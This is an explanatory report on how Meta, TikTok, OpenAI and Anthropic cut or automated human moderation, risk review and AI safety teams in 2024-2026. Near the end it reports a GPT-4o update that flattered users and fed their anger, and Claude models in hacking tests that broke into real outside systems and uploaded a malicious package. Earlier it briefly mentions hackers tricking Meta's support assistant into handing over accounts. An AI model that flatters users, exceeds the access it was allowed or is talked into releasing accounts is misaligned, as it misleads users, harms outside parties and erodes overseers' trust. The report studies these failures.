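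If that is right, the main loss is authority. Meta promises that people will handle appeals against disabled accounts, but that promise doesn't help a user whose case never reaches a person. The loss matters more as software makes more of the first decisions, because an appeal is often the only point at which a person can stop a mistake. A model may also make the same mistake on every similar post at once, whereas thousands of reviewers won't all judge those posts the same way.

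The evidence on wrongful takedowns is suggestive at best. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a roughly sixfold rise in the monthly rate. The group may have recorded more takedowns because it became better known, and some of the accounts may have deserved removal. Meta denied any political bias.

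During the rollout, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. The assistant was a customer-service tool whose tasks included password resets, not a moderator, but Meta had launched it in the same announcement as its AI moderation plans. According to Hutchinson, the company went ahead with those plans anyway.

### Meta's own error and prevalence figures

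Two of the measures Meta publishes are relevant to whether its moderation has become worse. *Enforcement precision* is the share of removals that were correct. *Prevalence* is the estimated share of content views that went to posts breaking the rules. Neither is the catch rate, *p*, but prevalence should rise if moderators or software miss more of these posts.

| Measure | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 |
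|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, Facebook | Over 90% | Not stated | About 91% |
| Precision, Instagram | Over 87% | Not stated | About 92% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | Not stated | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | Not stated | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | Not stated |

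The figures in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) don't show a collapse in enforcement. On Instagram, the share of removals that were wrong fell from as much as 13% to about 8% while Meta was bringing in the new systems. The prevalence of most kinds of violating content stayed about the same. Meta attributes the drop in nudity on Facebook to language models and the rise in violent content to world events. The second explanation is plausible, since wars produce violent videos, but the figure would also rise if Meta missed more violent posts.

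Meta first published precision for the third quarter of 2025, so there is no good baseline from before January of that year. It had earlier reported halving enforcement mistakes in the United States, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) then put the reduction at more than 75%. If these figures compare counts of mistakes, they could reflect Meta removing fewer posts. A company that removes a quarter as many posts at the same error rate makes 75% fewer wrongful removals. Zuckerberg's 2018 admission that reviewers were wrong more than one time in ten is close to what the 2025 precision figures imply, but he was describing all their decisions, including those to leave posts up.

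Meta has also changed how it measures prevalence. It estimates prevalence by having people label samples of content, and in late 2025 it attributed several rises to better training for those labellers, as it had for a rise in 2024. In March 2026 it announced that AI would help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. If one model misses a threat in Hungarian slang and a similar model labels the sample, the second may miss it too, and the threat may never appear in the figures.

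Automated systems can also fail suddenly. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled false positives for what Meta called a very brief period. The company didn't say how long the increase lasted or how many posts it affected.

Outsiders can check parts of this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires Meta, like X, to report how many moderators it has for each language. It also requires yearly audits by independent firms, which can examine Meta's moderation from the inside. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds, can overrule the company on individual posts, and in late 2025 it agreed to review how Meta disables accounts. Meta has committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That figure is hard to interpret because it includes recommendations Meta has only agreed to explore. The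 Board reviews selected cases, which can't be used to calculate an error rate, so the public still depends on Meta's own figures for that.

### The privacy review after Cambridge Analytica

Risk reviewers assess a feature before anyone can use it. They might ask whether a new friend-suggestion tool would let strangers find children. This is systemic oversight, and at Meta it has an unusual legal basis.

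In March 2018, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook was already under a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to protect users' privacy. In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken that order, partly by failing to maintain a proper privacy programme. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, roughly a month's revenue, and accept a stricter order, which took effect in April 2020.

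The order requires a "privacy review" of every new or modified product, service or practice before Facebook implements it, along with a record of how the company decided to deal with the risks. The FTC summarises these duties in its *C4365 Commission Order to Show Cause (Redacted Public)*. The order also sets up several layers of people to watch the reviewers:

- A privacy committee of independent directors approves the compliance officers who run the programme. Only that committee can remove them, so Zuckerberg can't, as FTC (2019) explained.
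- Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the programme complies. A false certification exposes them personally to civil and criminal penalties.
- An outside assessor, whom the company selects and the FTC approves, examines the programme every two years for 20 years. The assessor can't rely on management's assertions and meets the committee without management present, according to JD Supra.

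Few overseers of automated systems have such strong support for their independence. But the protection against dismissal covers the compliance officers, not the reviewers below them, who are ordinary employees. The personal certification puts legal risk on the executives with the most control, which is the opposite of a moral crumple zone.

The first outside assessment found a serious effort but "substantial" shortfalls, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. The public version of the 230-page report left out much of the explanation. In 2023 the FTC proposed barring Meta from launching any new or modified product until the outside assessor had confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied. Meta fought the proposal, and the FTC's list of filings in the case, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), includes a decision on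 whether the agency had the authority to modify the order.

### From a reviewer's approval to an instant decision

Until 2025, Meta's product teams could not send an update to billions of users until risk assessors had approved it. In May of that year, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) described internal documents under which software would handle up to 90% of these assessments. In the new process:

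1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases, an AI system gives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them.
3. The team itself verifies that it has met these requirements, and then launches.
4. People review the project if it involves new risks or if the team asks for their opinion, but no longer by default.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. This reply and the 90% figure could both be true, since most updates to an app are small. But NPR also found that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, where mistakes are not low-risk.

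Meta's software identifies low-risk projects using information from the people who want to launch them. If they haven't noticed that a feature could help a stalker, the questionnaire may not mention it, and no reviewer will see the project. Waymo's remote agents similarly depend on what the car reports.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that privacy is not what Meta mainly judges them on. NPR also reported that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. He thought some automation could improve the process if Meta didn't automate too much.

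In the automated cases, the new process weakens five of the six conditions. The reviewers lose the authority to block a launch, the time to debate it, and information about it, since they don't see the project at all. Judgement passes to people with less skill in privacy and less independence from the launch schedule. Attention might improve for the reviewers who remain, if they used to review hundreds of trivial updates and now see only the interesting ones.

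Audits could catch some of what the software misses, but only if they are large. If one automated approval in 100 is seriously wrong, an auditor who examines 50 approvals and recognises every error still has a 61% chance of finding none. Meta has not disclosed how many approvals it audits or what the audits have found.

### The October 2025 layoffs

About five months after NPR's report, Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for product, told staff that the company no longer needed as many people in some of these roles. Meta dismissed more than 100 people, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Protti wrote that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent and automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", but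 Meta published no figures to support this.

Meta also merged several teams under the name "Regulatory Compliance Programs", Srivastava reports in *Meta to replace manual reviews with automation in new restructuring move*. The new name suggests a narrower purpose than "risk", because a feature can comply with every regulation and still hurt people. The automation and layoffs clearly changed people's duties, but there is no public evidence that the new name did.

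Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* offers a more favourable reading of the cuts. Meta had grown quickly since 2020, so its early compliance work may well have been clumsy, and a company that builds better controls needs fewer people to do manual work. The known parts of Protti's memo also referred to automation in general rather than to AI. This reading may be true of routine checks, such as whether a feature stores data for too long, but it is less persuasive for judgements about how people might misuse something new. Nobody outside Meta knows how many reviewers it had before the cuts, so 100 could be a small or a large share of them.

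The layoffs don't necessarily break the FTC's order. The order requires a review before each launch and a record of the decision, but the FTC's summary doesn't specify that a person must do the review. An instant decision by software might count if it assesses the risks. The order applies to privacy, but Meta's reviewers also considered violence, misinformation and harm to children. For those risks, Meta had more freedom to drop human review in the United States. Its European headquarters in Ireland kept control over decisions about products and data in the EU, according to the internal announcement that NPR saw.

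The FTC's order also lets an outside assessor regularly inspect the privacy reviewers' work from inside the company, as auditors do with Meta's moderation in the EU. The assessor can ask for the questionnaires, compare the software's decisions with a human expert's, and check whether the remaining staff can cope. The order's schedule puts the first assessment in late 2020 and another every two years after that, so the one due around the end of 2026 should be the first to cover both the automation and the layoffs. If the FTC releases it with as many redactions as the first, the public will learn little about what the assessor found.

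## TikTok: moderation moved from employees to contractors and software, 2024 to 2026

TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, began closing its in-house moderation teams in 2024 and passing their work to outside contractors and software. No known failure prompted the cuts, which TikTok described as a reorganisation that would make moderation faster and more consistent. The OECD's *TikTok Lays Off Moderators, Increases Reliance on AI for Content Moderation*, an entry in an automated database of AI incidents, classes the London cuts of August 2025 as a hazard because press reports described a risk to users but no harm. Like the cuts at X, this case serves as a comparison, in which the main change was who reviewed the videos.

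### Five rounds of cuts

Most of the sequence comes from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) and The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025):

| When | Where | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Netherlands | 300, the whole moderation team |
| October 2024 | Malaysia | About 500, mostly moderators |
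| October 2024 | UK | At least 125 at risk |
| Summer 2025 | Berlin | 150, the whole moderation team |
| August to December 2025 | London | More than 400 |

The UK figure for 2024 comes from a quick survey by the Communication Workers Union (CWU), in which 125 of 127 respondents said TikTok had told them their jobs were at risk. The UK division had about 500 workers at the time. Ten months later, TikTok put more than 400 London jobs at risk, so either the first round removed few people or the second included other teams.

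The second explanation is at least partly right. Quinn reports in *Campaigners Demand TikTok “Comes Clean” Over AI Job Cuts* that TikTok told MPs about a third of the London jobs were in a team that did work such as labelling data for AI. That would leave roughly 270 other jobs. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the British union federation, said the cuts effectively ended content moderation in London, which could be true even if TikTok's account is accurate.

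### What changes with the employer

When TikTok moves a review job to a contractor, the new moderator watches the same kind of video and applies the same rules. But this reclassification can change the moderator's pay, training and standing to question a rule.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found in 2022 that some moderators in Colombia, working for the contractor Teleperformance, earned as little as £235 a month, compared with about £2,000 for moderators in the UK. At those rates, TikTok could hire about eight moderators in Colombia for the price of one in the UK and, in principle, give each video more time. But the Bureau also found impossible performance targets, deductions from pay and poor psychological support. Moderators who lose money for working slowly have a reason to guess, which reduces both the time they spend on each video and their independence. TikTok replied that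 it was expanding its wellness services for moderators.

These findings come from one contractor in one country and don't show the conditions of the people who took over the work from London or Berlin. For example, Sky News saw moderator jobs advertised in Lisbon, where wages and labour law are closer to Britain's. The in-house jobs were also hurried. Each moderator in Berlin reviewed up to 1,000 videos a day, according to the union ver.di, which is one every 29 seconds in an eight-hour shift.

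Contract moderators can have the same language skills as employees, since an agency in Lisbon can hire native speakers of English or German. But moderators who live abroad may miss a new insult or a reference to local news. The move to contractors is more likely to reduce moderators' authority than their language skills, because contractors may find it harder than employees to dispute a rule, as at X.

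Some of the TikTok employees who lost their jobs had supervised outsourced moderators. Workplace Journal's *TikTok hit with second lawsuit over union member redundancies* (2026) describes four of them, London "Content Quality Analysts" who trained outsourced moderators and reviewed their decisions, as well as moderating videos themselves. Ali Law, TikTok's public policy director for northern Europe, told MPs that some of the people dismissed worldwide had trained teams to interpret the rules, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said TikTok had built up additional resources since. If these don't include people who check contractors' decisions, TikTok has cut its supervision of contractors while relying on them more.

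Law argues for software on the grounds that human moderators must trade speed against accuracy and AI does not. Software doesn't need an extra minute to think, but it has a different trade-off. Someone has to decide how sure it must be before it removes a video, and a low threshold catches more harmful videos but also removes more harmless ones. Berlin employees complained to their union that the software flagged rainbow Pride flags and missed videos that broke the rules. Their examples don't show how often this happened, or whether people would have done better.

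TikTok is too large to moderate without software. Law said users upload 100 million videos a day, and TikTok's own removal figures imply nearly four times that many. At the Berlin team's pace, watching even 100 million would take 100,000 moderators a day. TikTok's chief executive had promised the US Congress a safety workforce of just over 40,000.

### Moderators in the EU

TikTok's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act give totals for the people who moderate EU content. The figures below come from Kroet (2024), Social Media Today and TikTok:

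| Period | Moderators | Monthly EU users | Users per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 6,287 | 136 million | 22,000 |
| First half of 2024 | 6,354 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Second half of 2024 | 5,807 | 159 million | 27,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 | 178 million | 48,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 | 189 million | 51,000 |

The total fell by 41% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, and most of the drop came in 2025. TikTok still has far more moderators per user than X, which has at least 285,000 users per moderator.

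The publicised cuts explain at most about a third of the fall of about 2,600 moderators. The Dutch and Berlin teams had 450 people between them, and adding every London job brings the total to about 850. TikTok may also have ended contracts with outside firms, left jobs unfilled or changed how it counts moderators. Much of the fall could be outsourcing if the totals exclude contractors. If they include contractors, moving a job from an employee to a contractor would not lower them, and the fall would mostly reflect work that software took over or that nobody does any more.

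In September 2023, before the cuts, TikTok had about 860 German-speaking moderators and more than 650 French-speaking ones, and a third of its moderators worked in English, according to Euronews (2023). By the first half of 2024, Kroet reports, TikTok had reduced all three groups but added moderators who were not assigned to any language, so the total rose slightly. Those moderators can recognise nudity in videos from any country but can't judge whether a joke in German is a threat.

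TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and none for Maltese or Irish. It could still say it covered an official language of every EU country, because English is official in Malta and Ireland. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week. Six Estonian moderators are just enough for that, but if their number fell in proportion to TikTok's total number of moderators, only three or four would remain, which is too few.

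### What the automated share leaves out

TikTok often cites the share of removals that software makes without a human. In the EU, this share was 62% in 2023 and 80% a year later, according to TikTok (2024). It reached 94.1% in the first half of 2026. The worldwide share was 87% at the end of 2025, based on the totals in Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

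Suppose software removes *A* harmful videos, people remove *H*, and both miss *M*. The automated share is

*A* / (*A* + *H*).

The automated share doesn't include the missed videos, *M*. In a hypothetical example, users upload 1,000 harmful videos. Software removes 720, moderators remove 180 and 100 stay up, so the automated share is 80%. The company then dismisses most of its moderators, and the rest remove only 46. The software hasn't improved, but the automated share rises to 94%, and 234 videos stay up instead of 100.

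TikTok's share first rose from 62% to 80% while the number of moderators was still growing, so software must really have taken on more of the work. The later rise is harder to interpret because moderators were leaving. TikTok also began to count comments in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights, so the latest EU figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

Another often-cited statistic is that TikTok removes over 99% of violating videos before anyone reports them. This is a percentage of the videos TikTok removed, so it too excludes violating videos that stayed up.

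TikTok (2026) gave MPs a fuller comparison in a letter that April:

| Worldwide | Q4 2024 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 153 million | 175 million |
| Removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Removed before anyone saw them | 80.1% | 93% |
| Misinformation videos removed | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |

By these figures, the number of videos that someone saw before TikTok removed them fell from about 30 million to 12 million. This is the best evidence that the new arrangement works, since faster software would produce such a drop. But the number would also fall if fewer people were left to find the videos that the software missed at upload, because the table leaves out harmful videos that are never removed. The MPs had asked whether there was more or less misinformation on TikTok than a year before, which can't be determined from a count of removals.

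### Appeals and reversals

TikTok's accuracy rate measures wrong removals. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives a rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. In the second half, the first period to include comments, later checks confirmed 97.6% of automated removals in the EU. The error rate tripled from 0.8% to 2.4%, though comments may be harder to judge. Of about 105 million automated removals in that half-year, about 2.5 million were mistakes. Worldwide, TikTok reinstated 8.4 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, equal to nearly 5% of those it removed.

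Under the Digital Services Act, EU users can also challenge a moderation decision before an independent dispute body. TikTok's report for the second half of 2024 lists 17 rulings against the company, 13 in its favor, and 29 cases that ended without a ruling. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* gives a reversal rate of 52% for the large platforms together.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, provides rare evidence about harmful posts that platforms leave up. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it overturned 83% of the TikTok decisions it reviewed on keeping up posts that users had reported as hate speech, compared with 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. People mostly pursue a dispute when they think they have a strong case, so TikTok's overall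 error rate must be much lower than 83%. The other platforms' figures have the same bias, however, and TikTok still did worst. Without a figure from before the cuts, nobody can tell whether the cuts made TikTok's moderation worse.

Better outside evidence would require data that TikTok controls. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok gave researchers too little access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of 439 million entries from eight platforms in the EU's public database of moderation decisions, found that the database doesn't record the language of the content. Researchers therefore can't use it to check whether moderation in Dutch became worse after TikTok dismissed its Dutch team.

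### What MPs and regulators asked

The Dutch dismissals reached the European Parliament first. In *Lay-off of TikTok's entire content moderation team in the Netherlands* (2024), a member asked whether a platform with no moderators in the country could meet its legal duties. The European Commission (2025) replied that the law sets no specific rules on moderation resources and allows automation, but requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately. It also said it was in close contact with TikTok. Its preliminary findings against TikTok in July 2026 concerned the design of children's accounts, not the number of moderators.

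In Britain, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to TikTok in October 2025 to ask how many jobs it would cut, whether it had assessed the risks and who would do the work instead. Law replied on November 7 that the evidence suggested moderation would become faster and more effective "through the use of AI, third parties and specialist teams". He included neither the data nor a risk assessment, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this "deeply concerning".

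Law also wrote that the cuts remained "proposals only". Sky News reported that by then more than 400 workers had signed agreements to leave and only five were still in consultation. Workers said that after signing they had handed in their laptops and lost access to TikTok's systems. Law later told the committee that the consultation had not formally ended when he wrote. That may be correct in employment law, but moderators who had lost access could no longer oversee content.

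Law told the committee in March 2026 that TikTok tests such changes first and had shared some of the data with Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom does not appear to have published the data or ruled on the cuts. The MPs also raised a police report, published that day, that sex offenders had used TikTok's virtual gifts to reward children for performing acts on livestreams. One MP said a human would have spotted this instantly, which may be right if a human had been watching the stream. Nobody showed that the abuse began after the cuts. TikTok's rules already banned under-18s from receiving such gifts, so the weakness was in enforcement.

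### The cancelled union vote

London moderators planned to vote on union recognition on August 29, 2025. TikTok announced the cuts a week earlier, on August 22, according to The Independent. Two moderators began legal action in December, and the four quality analysts followed early in 2026. TikTok denies trying to stop the union and says its only aim was better moderation.

The timing is the strongest evidence for the workers. Workplace Journal's *TikTok faces legal action over unlawful union busting in London* (2025) reports that they also cite company documents from May, which set out a plan to keep human moderation in London until at least the end of 2025. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the workers stayed on the payroll until December 30, and a plan that runs only to the end of the year suggests that TikTok was already considering what to do afterwards. Foxglove's *TikTok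 faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*, a press release from the group that supports the claimants, says TikTok also promised in June to hire hundreds more moderators. Workplace Journal reports that the announcement was for more than 500 UK jobs but doesn't say they were for moderators.

TikTok had already cut teams in the Netherlands, Malaysia and Berlin, and had threatened London jobs a year earlier, which supports the view that the London cuts were part of a global plan. Such a plan doesn't explain why TikTok told the London moderators a week before the vote, but TikTok could have had a genuine plan and also brought the announcement forward. Under UK law a dismissal is automatically unfair if union activity was the main reason for it, so the tribunal would have to decide whether it was. The claims were still pending when the law firm Collyer Bristow (2026) summarised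 them in May 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

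## OpenAI and Anthropic: safety teams and the people who check tests, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, employ some people to test the next model for faults, ideally before the public uses it, and others to research how to control models that nobody has built yet. Cutting testers can let a fault into the next release, while cutting researchers may make no visible difference for years.

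OpenAI dissolved three research and advisory teams between 2024 and 2026, and no known model failure prompted any of these changes. After models failed at OpenAI in April 2025 and at Anthropic in 2026, the companies first changed how they approved releases or ran tests in response.

### Teams that OpenAI formed and dissolved

| Team | Dates | Task | Staff | Could it delay a release? | Where its people and duties went |
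|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Research on controlling AI far more capable than people | Unclear | No known power | Other research teams, though many people left |
| Preparedness | From October 2023 | Tests models for dangerous abilities | Unclear | It advises, executives decide | Still testing models in 2025, after several changes of leader |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for advanced AI | Unclear | No known power | The chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams |
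| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | 7 | No known power | Other teams |
| Model Behavior | Until September 2025 | Shaping how ChatGPT talks to people | About 14 | It could object | The team that trains finished models |

OpenAI set up Superalignment to work out how people could control an AI system more capable than all of humanity combined. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to use over four years. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept this promise and that managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity. Computing power limits how many experiments a research team can run. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a machine that knows more than they do.

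The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI then dissolved the team and merged it into its other research.

That could have been an improvement, because safety researchers who sit with the people building a model may influence it sooner. But it only works if the researchers stay. By August, at least eight more had left, including John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April and was estimating from outside the company, told Fortune that only about 16 remained of roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. Still, Sutskever, Leike and the other eight would make up a third of a group of 30.

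OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024) that he was leaving partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the rest of its staff joined other teams. Brundage arranged for some projects to pass to the month-old Mission Alignment team.

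Early in 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". Any project that had come from AGI Readiness therefore had to end or move to another team for the second time in about 16 months.

In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Mission Alignment, however, was a team for communicating OpenAI's mission to the public and to employees, according to a TechCrunch article quoted on Ftrain, a personal website. If that is accurate, closing the team removed no check on any model, and Achiam's new title didn't take him away from testing. A count of OpenAI teams with "alignment" in their names would have treated the loss of Superalignment and of Mission Alignment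 as equally serious.

### Who can hold back a model

OpenAI's Preparedness team is the team closest to release decisions, but it has no authority over them. It tests whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. Executives then decide whether to release the model, and the board can overrule them.

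OpenAI created a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, on May 28, 2024, less than two weeks after Leike's criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was initially a member. He left the committee in September, when it became independent under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said the committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This reorganisation strengthened the authority and independence of oversight more than any other at OpenAI in 2024, at least on paper. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release.

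A committee like this depends on what the testers find, and they may not have had enough time to find much. *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (The Washington Post, 2024) reported that OpenAI compressed testing of GPT-4o into about a week before its May 2024 launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that staff and outside testers now sometimes had only days. One person who had tested the older GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

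OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This is plausible for faults that existing tests check for, but less convincing for the kind of fault that took two months to find.

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests the company's models for the worst risks, also kept changing leaders. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to other research in July 2024 and was advertising for another head in December 2025. The team kept its name throughout, so a record of titles alone would not show these changes.

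### The update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and fed people's anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Sycophancy here means a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear.

The update's results in OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good results and launched the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

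The user trial could not have exposed this fault. The update had partly trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and many people give a thumbs-up to flattery, so a more flattering model may score better in such a trial. The automated tests were unlikely to expose it either, because none that counted towards the decision measured flattery. Only the expert testers noticed something wrong, and they had the information, skill and time to form an impression but lacked authority. xAI's tutors had a similar problem, since engineers decided what to do with their ratings of Grok.

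OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday, April 27, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering version was therefore in wide use for roughly four days, in a product that hundreds of millions of people used every week.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy and let some volunteers try models earlier. No one's title changed, but if OpenAI follows the new rule, the same testers' impressions could now stop a release, which directly fixes the earlier failure.

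There is little evidence on whether they have used this power. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that in early measurements, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 specifically to flatter less. In the arithmetic of oversight, that training reduces *L*, the rate of errors, while *p*, the share of errors that people catch, is still unknown. OpenAI could show that *p* had risen by publishing a list of launches it had delayed because testers objected.

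About four months later, in September 2025, OpenAI merged the Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers who shaped ChatGPT's personality, into Post Training, the much larger group that turns a raw model into a finished product. TechCrunch reported the merger in *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* (2025). The team's founder, Joanne Jang, left to start a new research group at OpenAI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the merger would bring the team's work closer to core model development.

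Chen didn't present the merger as a response to the April failure. Researchers inside Post Training can spot an unhealthy reward, such as the one based on thumbs-up ratings, before anyone trains a model on it, which is much better than sensing something odd a few days before launch. But they now work for the group whose product they would have to criticise. The safety reforms after crashes at Uber and Cruise did the opposite, moving people away from the teams whose work they judged. Which effect is larger depends on whether someone outside Post Training still tests the finished model, as OpenAI's promise about expert testers implies.

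### David Robinson's resignation

The most detailed recent criticism from a departing employee concerns OpenAI's general approach more than any one team. David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He did not run safety at OpenAI, despite the headline of Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of other media reports. The article itself calls him head of the "safety systems transparency team" and says he left during a reshuffle of safety staff.

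In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) introduces an interview in which he repeated this.

Robinson's main argument was against iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that his examples included a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He wanted rigour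 closer to that of a nuclear plant.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The News International mentions that OpenAI paused training around the time of the resignation. The pause fits Robinson's description rather well if executives ordered it, perhaps after an embarrassing incident, but if safety staff could order it, they had more authority than he suggests.

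OpenAI could undo the flattering update within days, and it learned from real users how much damage a reward based on thumbs-up ratings can do. Trial and error may be a reasonable method for faults like that, though some people in a fragile state may have acted on bad advice in the meantime. But nobody can undo a break-in at another company in the same way. OpenAI also didn't need to release the flattering update to learn of the problem, because its testers had already sensed it.

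Robinson knew the safety reports better than almost anyone, so his view of whether there was enough time for care deserves weight. But it is one person's view, and people who leave over safety are likely to be more worried than those who stay. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to take away their vested shares if they refused. It dropped the practice after Vox revealed it that month. Silence from people who left before then is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

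The position of the safety staff who remain is hard to judge. Bot Mutiny also mentions a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over an alleged leak of sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link with Robinson's resignation, and a company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who leaks. But a tester who sees three colleagues leave may become more careful about whom she tells about a worrying result, even inside the company.

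### Anthropic's models on real systems

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed tests in which models had reached beyond their test environments.

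In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models in its four cases had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. The assessment does not cover a fifth case, which British government testers reported.

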